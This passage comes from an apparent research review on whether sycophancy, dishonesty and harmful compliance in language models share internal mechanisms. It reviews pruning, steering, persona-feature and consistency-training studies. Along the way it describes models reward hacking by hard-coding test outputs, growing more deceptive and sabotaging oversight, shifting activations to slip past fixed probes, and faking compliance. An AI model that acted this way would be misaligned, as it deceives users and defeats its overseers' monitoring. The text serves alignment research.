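Separate components can also have a common cause in training. If raters reward both praise and false agreement because they like pleasant replies, preference training may strengthen a separate component for each. Removing one component would then leave the other intact, despite their common cause.

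Overlap can come from how researchers define a persona. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes its "evil" persona as seeking to harm people "using deception and cruelty as tools". A direction that researchers extract from this persona is likely to affect both honesty and harm, because the examples contain both deception and cruelty.

### Cutting out harmful answers

The most direct evidence for separation comes from pruning. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers but not to do ordinary tasks. They first collected harmful responses from versions of the models that could no longer refuse. For each weight $W$, they then calculated

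$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the harmful response. Setting the weight to zero changes this loss by about $-I$. A negative score therefore means that the harmful response would become less likely without the weight. From the weights with the most negative scores, the researchers removed any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and pruned the rest.

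The researchers pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful responses fell sharply, even when the researchers had also removed the model's ability to refuse. When they allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points, the harmfulness score fell by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B and by more than 90% in two larger Qwen models. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

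Different kinds of harmful output depended on many of the same weights. For example, pruning the weights for writing malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. These weights hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions.

Pruning also changed the models in other ways. Among the general tests, scores fell the most on instruction following, and the models became more cautious about subjects close to those they had learned to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless financial questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions but often apologized first. Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored part of the ability to write harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the knowledge behind them.

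### Judging harm and producing it

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. This test roughly separates moral judgment from moral conduct, and they report that judgment remained largely intact.

After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B could still judge harm, but they more often labelled harmless requests as harmful. Llama labelled 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones as harmful before pruning, and 100% and 32% afterwards. The gap between the two rates fell from 97 points to 68. In Qwen, it fell from 99 to 82.

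In the reverse experiment, one method of pruning refusal left Qwen able to write fluent but wrong explanations of why a request was harmful. Asked what was harmful about pirating software, the model answered that "pirate software" might mean software acquired from pirate ships. The researchers could also prune Qwen's ability to detect harm while leaving most other abilities intact. In Llama, they could not do this without damaging trivia accuracy and the coherence of its answers. Moral judgment therefore seems to have its own components in Qwen but to depend on general language ability in Llama.

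### Factual recall is not honesty

As a control, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, pruning increasing numbers of the weights that supported answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, whereas pruning the weights for harmful generation had removed it with little loss of knowledge.

This is unsurprising, because detailed harmful advice needs facts. It is also weak evidence about honesty, because the assistant in the simulated shop misreported facts that were in its prompt. The pruning study's general tests included TruthfulQA, but that test measures accuracy rather than honesty.

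Pruning could test honesty more directly if researchers collected false claims like those the shop assistant made, then found the weights that support these claims but not honest answers to the same customers. If pruning those weights also reduced harmful help or undeserved moral approval, the failures would share parts. The false claims should be harmless, because if they hurt someone, the method might also select weights that support harm.

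### Separation grows during training

Orgad and colleagues repeated the harm experiment on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while trivia accuracy fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The last column gives the results after they had removed the model's ability to refuse.

| Checkpoint | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal removed |
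|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | Not tested |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, whereas after DPO it impaired harmful generation itself. Ten points is a large allowance for a model that initially answered only about 44% of the trivia questions, but a 5-point limit gave a similar contrast, with reductions of 38.5% after SFT and 83.1% after DPO.

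Preference optimization may therefore have concentrated the weights for harmful answers into a set that researchers can remove. Orgad and colleagues do not attribute this to DPO specifically, since its data and the additional training could also be responsible. Either way, training on harm can shape how a model's weights are arranged. If raters consistently penalize harmful answers but rarely notice falsehoods, the weights for harm may become distinct while those for dishonesty remain mixed with the weights for ordinary language. The two failures would then look separate inside the model partly because raters had treated them differently.

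The weights also differed in location. Removing refusal required changes in only five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model tested, while the weights for harmful answers were spread much more widely. Refusal therefore seems to block the ability to write harmful answers without removing it, and changing a few layers can disable that block.

### False agreement, true agreement and praise

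A similar separation appears within sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer when nobody suggested an answer. In one example, the user says, "I believe 18-12 = 5." The researchers also varied whether the reply praised the user, with lines such as "You are brilliant."

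In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and it rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every layer. Several other models showed the same pattern.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 does not require two unrelated kinds of agreement. Suppose the activations contain a component $a$ that marks agreement with the user and, at right angles to it, a component $t$ that marks whether the user's claim is true. If true and false claims are equally common, and so are agreement and disagreement, the direction for true agreement is proportional to $a+t$ and the direction for false agreement to $a-t$. Their cosine similarity is

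$$\frac{|a|^2-|t|^2}{|a|^2+|t|^2}$$

The similarity falls from 0.99 when $t$ is 7% as long as $a$ to 0.07 when $t$ is 93% as long. The model could therefore first represent that it is agreeing and later add whether the claim is true, while the same agreement component remains part of both directions.

Steering changed each behaviour with little effect on the other two. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, and the larger of the effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering the model away from true agreement changed the rate of true agreement by 8.7 points, and the larger side effect averaged 0.4 points.

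However, these two tests could hardly have detected a shared agreement component. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering it towards or away from agreement could change only one of those two rates by much.

A harder test, using TruthfulQA questions with suggested answers, left both rates more room to change. Without steering, 49.8% of the model's replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. The intended effect of steering was 4.5 times the largest side effect for false agreement, but only 2.9 times for true agreement. In the simpler tests, Vennemeyer and colleagues had required a ratio of at least 3 to call steering selective, so the separation seems less clean here.

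The evidence that praise is separate from false agreement is stronger, because both started near zero and could have risen together. Both behaviours can please a user, and the same raters may reward both, yet the model can increase one without the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether excusing a user's cruelty depends on the direction for false agreement, the direction for praise or neither. They also leave open how false agreement relates to deception.

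### Exploitation without deception

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tested the main question more directly by trying to make a model treat other people badly and checking whether it also lied. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer 140 items from personality questionnaires, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then chose the three sparse-autoencoder features that best distinguished the manipulative responses from the kind ones. The features' labels were manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

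Strengthening the three features raised the average score on 12 questions about behaviour from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (from 2.00 to 4.00) and to take credit for a team's work. The two questions about deception asked about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, and both scores stayed at 1.00.

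This may be a floor effect. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of giving any answer other than 1 to the question about the car. If steering multiplies the odds by ten, the chance rises to only about 1%, and the five trials Berg and Lulla ran would usually still produce five answers of 1. The exploitation questions started higher, so a similar increase in the odds could have been much easier to see.

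The model's answers to the two deception questions can change, however. When the researchers told it to be "deeply Machiavellian", its average score rose to 4.83. Both deception scores must have risen, because if either had stayed at 1, the average could not have exceeded 4.67. Steering therefore left unchanged two answers that a stronger intervention moved.

Another test of deception is poor evidence that steering spares honesty. The model played a game in which it saw the payoffs from two options and sent a message to someone who trusted it. Its answers were identical in every condition, even the Machiavellian one, which instructed it to manipulate people. It also chose the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs, which suggests that it was relying on a default answer.

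The categories also overlap. One exploitation question was about letting a useful misunderstanding continue, and its score rose from 2.00 to 3.60. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the steered model became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both involve misleading someone by silence. The results may therefore separate exploitation from some explicit forms of deception in this one model, but not from dishonesty in general.

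The experiment also shows that a feature's label is weak evidence of what the feature does. Berg and Lulla found three other features by searching for words such as "narcissistic". Strengthening these made the model describe itself in darker terms, but its score on the behaviour questions did not rise. Strengthening an honesty feature chosen by its label could likewise fail to make the model behave more honestly.

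### When truthfulness weakens refusal

Other evidence suggests that factual errors and refusal share internal parts. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, trained a small adapter to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. From the adapter they got a single direction that should make the model less accurate when steered along and more accurate when steered against. The table shows accuracy on questions not used in that training and the share of replies to two sets of harmful requests that an automatic classifier judged unsafe.

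| Steering strength (negative is towards truthfulness) | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| +1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Truthfulness rose as safety fell, but the change was abrupt. At −2, accuracy had risen by only 1.2 points and the model still refused almost everything. At −3 and beyond, accuracy rose much more and refusals dropped sharply.

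Strong steering may simply have damaged the model. Some sample replies begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", and refusal may be one of the first abilities to fail because it depends on a few layers. Even the rise in accuracy could partly reflect damage. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the same model scored 34.8% on the standard single-answer version of TruthfulQA, so the steering test must have used different questions or scoring. If it offered four or five options, the unsteered model scored below chance, and damage that made it answer at random would have raised its score to between 20% and 25%.

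Steering in random directions at the same strength would help answer this question, as would testing unrelated abilities at −5. If random directions also destroyed refusal, the table would show that refusal is fragile, not that it shares parts with factual errors.

Two existing methods of improving truthfulness also increased unsafe replies from Llama-3-8B. One strengthens attention heads linked to truthful answers, and the other edits activations in a learned "truthful" space. These results make it less likely that the effect was an accident of one direction. However, even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so different interventions may produce the same side effect without acting on the same components.

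### Attention heads with two jobs

To look for shared parts, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. For each question $x$, they measured how much the log-probability of the right and wrong answers fell:

$$C(x)=\big[\log P(y_{\text{wrong}})-\log P_{-\text{head}}(y_{\text{wrong}})\big]-\big[\log P(y_{\text{right}})-\log P_{-\text{head}}(y_{\text{right}})\big]$$

A positive $C$ means the head supports the wrong answer more than the right one. For example, if switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, $C$ is 0.4. The researchers repeated the procedure with harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a harmful reply. Many of the heads that supported wrong answers also supported refusal. Switching off 20 of these heads and strengthening others that opposed refusal led to many more unsafe replies.

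Some of this overlap may come from the method. Both tests asked the model to choose between options labelled A and B, so a head that helps the model select a letter could appear on both lists. The researchers also located the refusal heads with 157 requests that had got past the steered model's safeguards. Those requests were especially likely to involve components that the truthfulness steering affects.

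Some overlap would also occur by chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if each list contained 200, about 39 would appear on both. It would help to know how many heads each list shares with an unrelated A-or-B test. To show that a head does both jobs, researchers would also need to check that switching off the shared heads makes answers both more accurate and less safe.

Even if these heads contribute to both honesty and refusal, they do not make honesty and conduct fail together. The same change to the heads improves truthfulness but weakens refusal, so sharing them creates a trade-off. A common cause that worsens both would have to act through something else, or alter these heads in a way the experiment did not test.

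Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that safety training created the overlap by suppressing information along with harmful answers. They studied models that had already gone through that training, so they could not tell whether the overlap existed before it. Repeating the head analysis on successive OLMo 3 checkpoints would show when the overlap appears.

### Separating the two jobs

Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to protect refusal while fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads and used it to find features linked to refusal but not to wrong answers. During training, they removed the part of each update that would have changed those features:

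$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$$

$g$ is the proposed update, and $\Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$ is its projection onto the refusal features. For example, if $g$ were $(3,4)$ and refusal lay along the second axis, training would apply only $(3,0)$.

They tested the method on commonsense questions, with and without harmful examples making up 10% of the added data. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning using the same kind of small adapter.

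| Training data | Method | Commonsense accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Clean | Protected refusal | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| With harmful examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.6% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| With harmful examples | Protected refusal | 82.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

TruthfulQA scores did not fall. On the single-answer version, the protected model scored 36.5% after clean training and 37.8% after training with harmful examples, up from 34.8% before training. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left 40.0% of AdvBench replies unsafe after the harmful training, so the choice of features mattered.

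The comparison isn't entirely even, because the protected version used 200 additional harmful prompts to identify what to preserve. But the result suggests that an attention head can contribute to both refusal and factual errors through different features. Whether two behaviours share a part therefore depends on the size of the part, and finding that they share a head does not rule out correcting them separately at the level of features.

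### Personas that carry several behaviours

The character the model is playing could be a larger shared component. OpenAI researchers investigated this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, car maintenance and mathematics. One version trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's activity before and after this training. They steered the model with the 1,000 features that looked most relevant, then kept the ten that controlled misaligned answers most strongly. One of these ten was most active in text from toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

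This feature was active in all the misaligned models the researchers examined, including those trained on mostly harmless errors in mathematics. Training on errors can therefore strengthen a component that also promotes malicious advice. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on answers so absurd that they implied a mocking character.

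The experiment counted malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment. It did not test whether the same feature makes a model contradict its own beliefs. Elsewhere in the paper, models that learned to exploit real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned, which suggests that deception can rise separately.

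OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up dated December 2025, examined the features that became less active after the same training. Several concern answering questions or giving advice. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%.

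Weakening many of these protective features in the original model caused little misalignment, whereas strengthening the toxic feature made the model misaligned. Losing the role of a helpful assistant may therefore allow bad behaviour without being enough to cause it. That role could support both honesty and good conduct, since people expect both from an assistant. To test this, researchers would need to restore the feature for that role and check whether the model also stops lying about facts it has been given.

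The way researchers choose features can make the link between dishonesty and harm look closer than it is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reuses OpenAI's approach and first ranks features by how much training changed them. The researchers then selected features by hand, favoring those with descriptions such as toxic content and deceptive language. Steering with a group of features chosen this way cannot show whether one feature produces both dishonesty and harm or different features produce each.

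### One direction of misalignment or several

The persona findings also leave open whether all emergent misalignment arises in the same way. An informal analysis on a research forum compared directions from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found three groups. Two models trained on bad medical advice had similar directions, as did two trained on risky financial and sporting advice. Profane and malicious models formed a looser third group, whose average direction was about 100 degrees from that of the medical group.

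If these groups reflect separate mechanisms, a model could learn to give careless advice without adopting a hostile character. But directions at right angles can still affect the same behaviour. In the same analysis, the advice models became more misaligned when the directions from the profane and malicious models were added to them. The directions also came from slightly different layers, so the angles between them are harder to interpret.

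Orgad and colleagues identified weights that contributed to emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice. When they pruned these weights from the original model before fine-tuning it, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment on other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights found with one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another, even between the medical and financial data, which the forum analysis had placed in separate groups.

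Those weights were not the same as the ones for harmful answers. Removing the harmful-answer weights reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less. Helping with a harmful request and volunteering malicious advice therefore seem to depend on partly different parts of the model. Because two harmful behaviours can differ in this way, finding that one kind of lie and one kind of harm use different parts would be weak evidence about other kinds of lies and harms.

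## Interventions that change one failure and leave the other

An intervention can show that two failures respond differently even when nobody knows which parts of the model produce them. If it makes a model less harmful but more sycophantic, that is evidence against a single common cause. But an intervention may act on only one consequence of a shared cause. In the earlier example of the sales and advice batches, a filter that blocked false product claims would stop the dishonest sales pitches, but raters would still reward replies that tell users what they hope to hear. The most informative experiments change the suspected cause itself and then measure both failures.

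### Making a model agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when a question is reworded or repeated. It needs few or no human labels because the model's own outputs serve as the targets. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of this training on 108 deliberately flawed models.

They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned each copy to have one flaw:

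- For reward hacking, the models learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.
- For emergent misalignment, they learned from 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice.
- For sycophancy, they saw about 20 examples about greatest common divisors, in which a user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The test was whether they would also confirm wrong answers.
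- For spurious correlation, they learned to associate the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews with a high rating.

The flawed model then went through consistency training. In five of the methods, it writes new answers to held-out prompts and is fine-tuned on them. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three responses. Diverse decoding generates three responses in different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. Multi-view keeps an answer only if the model gives a similar one in another format. Self-refinement has the model improve its draft, and self-rewarding has it put a score in front of its answer.

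The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a cue that might bias the model, such as a user's suggested answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond the same way to both prompts. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts.

The table shows the share of runs in which each flaw became less common and, in brackets, the average change in percentage points. It covers models with up to 20 billion parameters.

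| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 24% (+6.0) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 35% (+10.0) |
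| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 10% (+18.8) |

The five methods that generate answers reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs. Across all seven methods and all model sizes, sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, compared with half for spurious correlation, 63% for reward hacking and 72% for emergent misalignment. These shares slightly exaggerate the contrast, because a run with no change counts as one in which the flaw did not fall.

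### Stable and brittle flaws

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each flaw is. A model that always agrees with the user gives much the same reply however it generates its answer, so training on its own answers reinforces the habit. Reward hacks vary from one attempt to the next, so the same training tends to remove them.

To support this, they compared the answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The answers diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing the test cases. But this comparison measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model's behaviour is. The sycophancy task also consists of short arithmetic questions, which leave less room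 for variety than programming tasks, so sycophantic advice about a quarrel, for example, might vary much more.

Another possible explanation is that some methods select flawed answers. Like best-of-$N$ selection, these methods make a flaw more common when flawed answers tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user and always score higher than the rest. Choosing the best of three then produces flattery 87.5% of the time, because an honest answer is chosen only if all three are honest. If the scores are unrelated to flattery, the rate stays at 50%. In most of the cases that Africa and Mani measured, the share of flawed answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selection should have made little difference.

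They tested this with an ablation that removed selection. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trained on those answers. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points on average. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it had risen under four of the five methods that generate answers. It therefore seems that training a model on its own answers is enough to weaken its brittle flaws, while sycophancy rises only when the method does more than that.

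Africa and Mani attribute that rise to scoring and selection, but the evidence is mixed. Of the four methods that raised average sycophancy, only self-confidence chooses between several responses to the same prompt. With diverse decoding, which also does this, average sycophancy fell slightly. When the researchers compared matching runs, only multi-view raised sycophancy significantly more than the ablation did. They also used an independently trained reward model to choose between responses, which is closer to ordinary preference training. Sycophancy then fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

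### What the opposite effects can show

These results are evidence against the idea that a general improvement in alignment will reduce every failure. They are weaker evidence about whether failures share causes in preference training, because each model had only one flaw and the researchers installed each flaw with different data. The flaws therefore could not have shared training examples or a reward term, regardless of how the treatment affected them.

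The results also depend on the model. Under the answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version that had already been post-trained. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment fell every time, but reward hacking never fell and rose by 23 points on average. If reward hacking is brittle only in smaller models, stability has to be judged for each model's behaviour and not for a type of failure as a whole.

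The large effects of BCT and ACT may come partly from damage to the models' general abilities. After these treatments, the models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing would score about 25%. Such a model may be unable to hack a programming task or notice a wrong divisor. An earlier study found that both methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani suggest that their own models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to neutral prompts contained the flaw. This explanation fits the arithmetic task poorly, because a neutral prompt there contains no suggested answer to agree with.

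Consistency training also raised the models' average StrongREJECT score from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text interprets this as more compliance with harmful requests, which is how researchers normally read the scale, but an appendix describes the same increase as an improvement in safety. If the usual reading is right, a treatment can reduce one failure of conduct, volunteering bad advice, while increasing another, giving it on request.

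### Rewarding good moral arguments

Consistency can also improve without moral judgment improving. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better verdicts. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments at a time, compared every pair in both orders, and earned a reward for those it judged best.

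The training made the model more decisive. It used words such as "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". The table shows its results on three other benchmarks, including ELEPHANT, before and after training. The last column shows the untrained model's results with four chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before | After training | Four examples in the prompt |
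|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |
| Clears both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |

Training halved the inconsistency, but moral accuracy fell by 3.1 points and moral sycophancy hardly changed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict bases it on the nearest available premise, the one in the user's message. This would also explain why the trained model accepted the user's framing more often.

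The four examples in the prompt had a sharper effect, reducing moral sycophancy by 18.5 points while increasing acceptance of the user's framing by almost 24. The same intervention can therefore move even two forms of sycophancy in opposite directions. The examples also made the model declare 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5, so some of the drop in moral sycophancy may come from withholding judgment.

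The researchers trained only one model, once in each configuration. Choosing the moral of a fable tests reading as well as moral judgment. The experiment separates consistency, moral accuracy and moral sycophancy, but it does not show how any of the three relates to false claims, because the researchers did not measure honesty.

Some evidence suggests that the same social pressure can change models' moral judgments without changing factual ones. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented arguments for positions at different distances from the original rating. The models usually moved towards nearby positions and resisted distant ones. Qwen-3.7-Max, for example, became less confident in its original rating, and 80% of the lost probability went to a position two points away. Its answers to factual questions did not move,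 and two of the other three models showed no significant effect of distance on those questions. However, the researchers kept only factual questions that the models already answered confidently, which made movement on them less likely. The dilemmas also had no correct answer, so changing a rating was not necessarily a failure.

### Treating harm and dishonesty separately

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closer to the comparison this question needs, because it applies almost the same treatment to harmful compliance and to lying. A probe assigns a score $z(h)$ to the model's activation $h$ at each token, and a positive score indicates the unwanted behaviour. The training minimizes

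$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\;1+z(h_t)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the response. The first term pushes each token's score down to −1 and then stops. The KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original.

If the probe stays fixed, the model learns to move its activations past the probe's boundary while keeping the behaviour, so the researchers updated the probe after every training step. On 40 direct harmful requests, a single updated probe reduced the harmfulness score of a Mistral model from 0.73 to 0.06, and a set of 16 nonlinear probes reduced it to 0.01.

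The dishonesty experiment used a different model, Qwen3-14B, trained against probes that detect lying. On 100 prompts from MASK, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single probe and to 75% with the best set of probes. These answers remained coherent, unlike many from the harm-trained models.

The paper gives no honesty scores for the models trained against harm and no harmfulness score for the model trained against lying, so it doesn't show whether either treatment affects the other failure. When Mahmoud and colleagues protected refusal during fine-tuning, they measured ethical failures and accuracy, but not lying.

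There are hints of an effect in each direction. Some replies from the harm-trained models only appear to comply. One introduces a script for secretly mining cryptocurrency on somebody else's computer, but the code relies on functions that don't exist. The AI judge's instructions describe such replies as "deceptive", so the treatment may replace harmful help with a false claim to have helped. It may equally have damaged the model's ability to write the script, in which case the model isn't concealing anything.

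The honesty treatment may also have reduced one kind of harmful help. On MASK's requests for disinformation, the honesty score rose from 0.17 to 0.50 with a single probe. This is weak evidence, because the figures match one honest answer out of six before training and three out of six after. The researchers have published their checkpoints, so others could run MASK on the harm-trained models and StrongREJECT on the honesty-trained one without further training.

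Even a clear result would not identify what caused the failures. The researchers fine-tuned one of the Llama models trained against harm probes on 400 harmless conversations, and its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary safety-trained version barely changed. Training against probes had suppressed harmful answers but left the model prone to producing them again.

### Taking agreement out of the reward

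An intervention on the reward is closer to the suspected cause. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. As in their covariance result, $A(y)$ is 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_\beta$ is the model after ordinary training. If the model agreed in a share $p$ of its responses before training, the corrected model should agree no more often than that, but otherwise stay as close to $\pi_\beta$ as possible:

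$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_y\pi(y)A(y)\le p$$

Adding a multiplier $\beta\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(y)\,e^{-\beta\lambda A(y)}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta\,(r(y)-\lambda A(y))}$$

The second step uses the fact that $\pi_\beta$ is itself proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{\beta r}$. The corrected model is therefore what ordinary training would produce if the reward were $r-\lambda A$, with a fixed penalty for agreement. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The two cancel when

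$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, training at strength 1 raised false agreement from 30% to 41% because $m_1/m_0$ was $e^{0.5}$. A penalty of 0.5 brings it back to 30%.

The penalty changes how often the model agrees, but not which agreeing response it prefers over another. This makes it possible to predict its effect on any other behaviour for the same prompt. Let $q$ be the rate of agreement after ordinary training, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the rates of the other behaviour among agreeing and non-agreeing responses at that point. The penalty reduces the behaviour by

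$$(q-p)(g_1-g_0)$$

Suppose that after ordinary training, the model helps the user paste a supervisor's signature onto a document in 7.7% of the responses that endorse the user's false belief and 1.3% of the others, or 3.9% overall. The penalty removes the entire 11.4-point increase in false agreement, but this lowers the rate of harmful help by only $0.114\times0.064$, or about 0.7 points, to 3.2%.

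The derivation leads to a different prediction for each failure, leaving aside any spread from one prompt to another.

| Failure | Predicted effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed | Returns to its rate before preference training |
| Confirming a user's belief that they did nothing wrong | The same, if the researchers count that belief as false |
| Insisting that a user who admits fault did nothing wrong | No reduction, because the reply disagrees with the user |
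| Claiming that a television has a feature it lacks | No change if the customer has expressed no belief about it |
| Helping with harm | Falls only where the help tends to come with false agreement |
| Missing a wrong in a story about strangers | No change |

The penalty is too narrow to cover the television case, the clearest example of approval making a model dishonest, because a customer who asks for 8K resolution has expressed a wish, not a belief. Extending the penalty to replies that tell users what they hope to hear would cover this case, but it would also penalize accurate good news.

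The penalty also cannot reduce agreement below its level before preference training, which Yang and colleagues found was already high after SFT. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected responses less sycophantic. The penalty depends on an automatic detector of agreement, and the model may learn to support false beliefs in ways the detector misses. Researchers would also probably have to use the same $\lambda$ for every prompt, which would correct too much in some cases and too little in others.

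### Four models from one dataset

The question of a common cause calls for changing one suspected cause at a time and measuring both failures each time. This would require training four models from the same SFT checkpoint and the same preference dataset:

1. Train one model on the original comparisons.
2. Train another after neutralizing the bias towards agreement, by changing labels until agreement with the user no longer helps a response win when truthfulness and length are equal.
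3. Train another after neutralizing the harm labels, so that helping with harm no longer makes a response more or less likely to win.
4. Train the last one with both changes.

The dataset should make both failures more common. LMArena, whose users disliked refusals, is therefore more suitable than HH, where neutralizing the harm labels would probably make the model's conduct worse.

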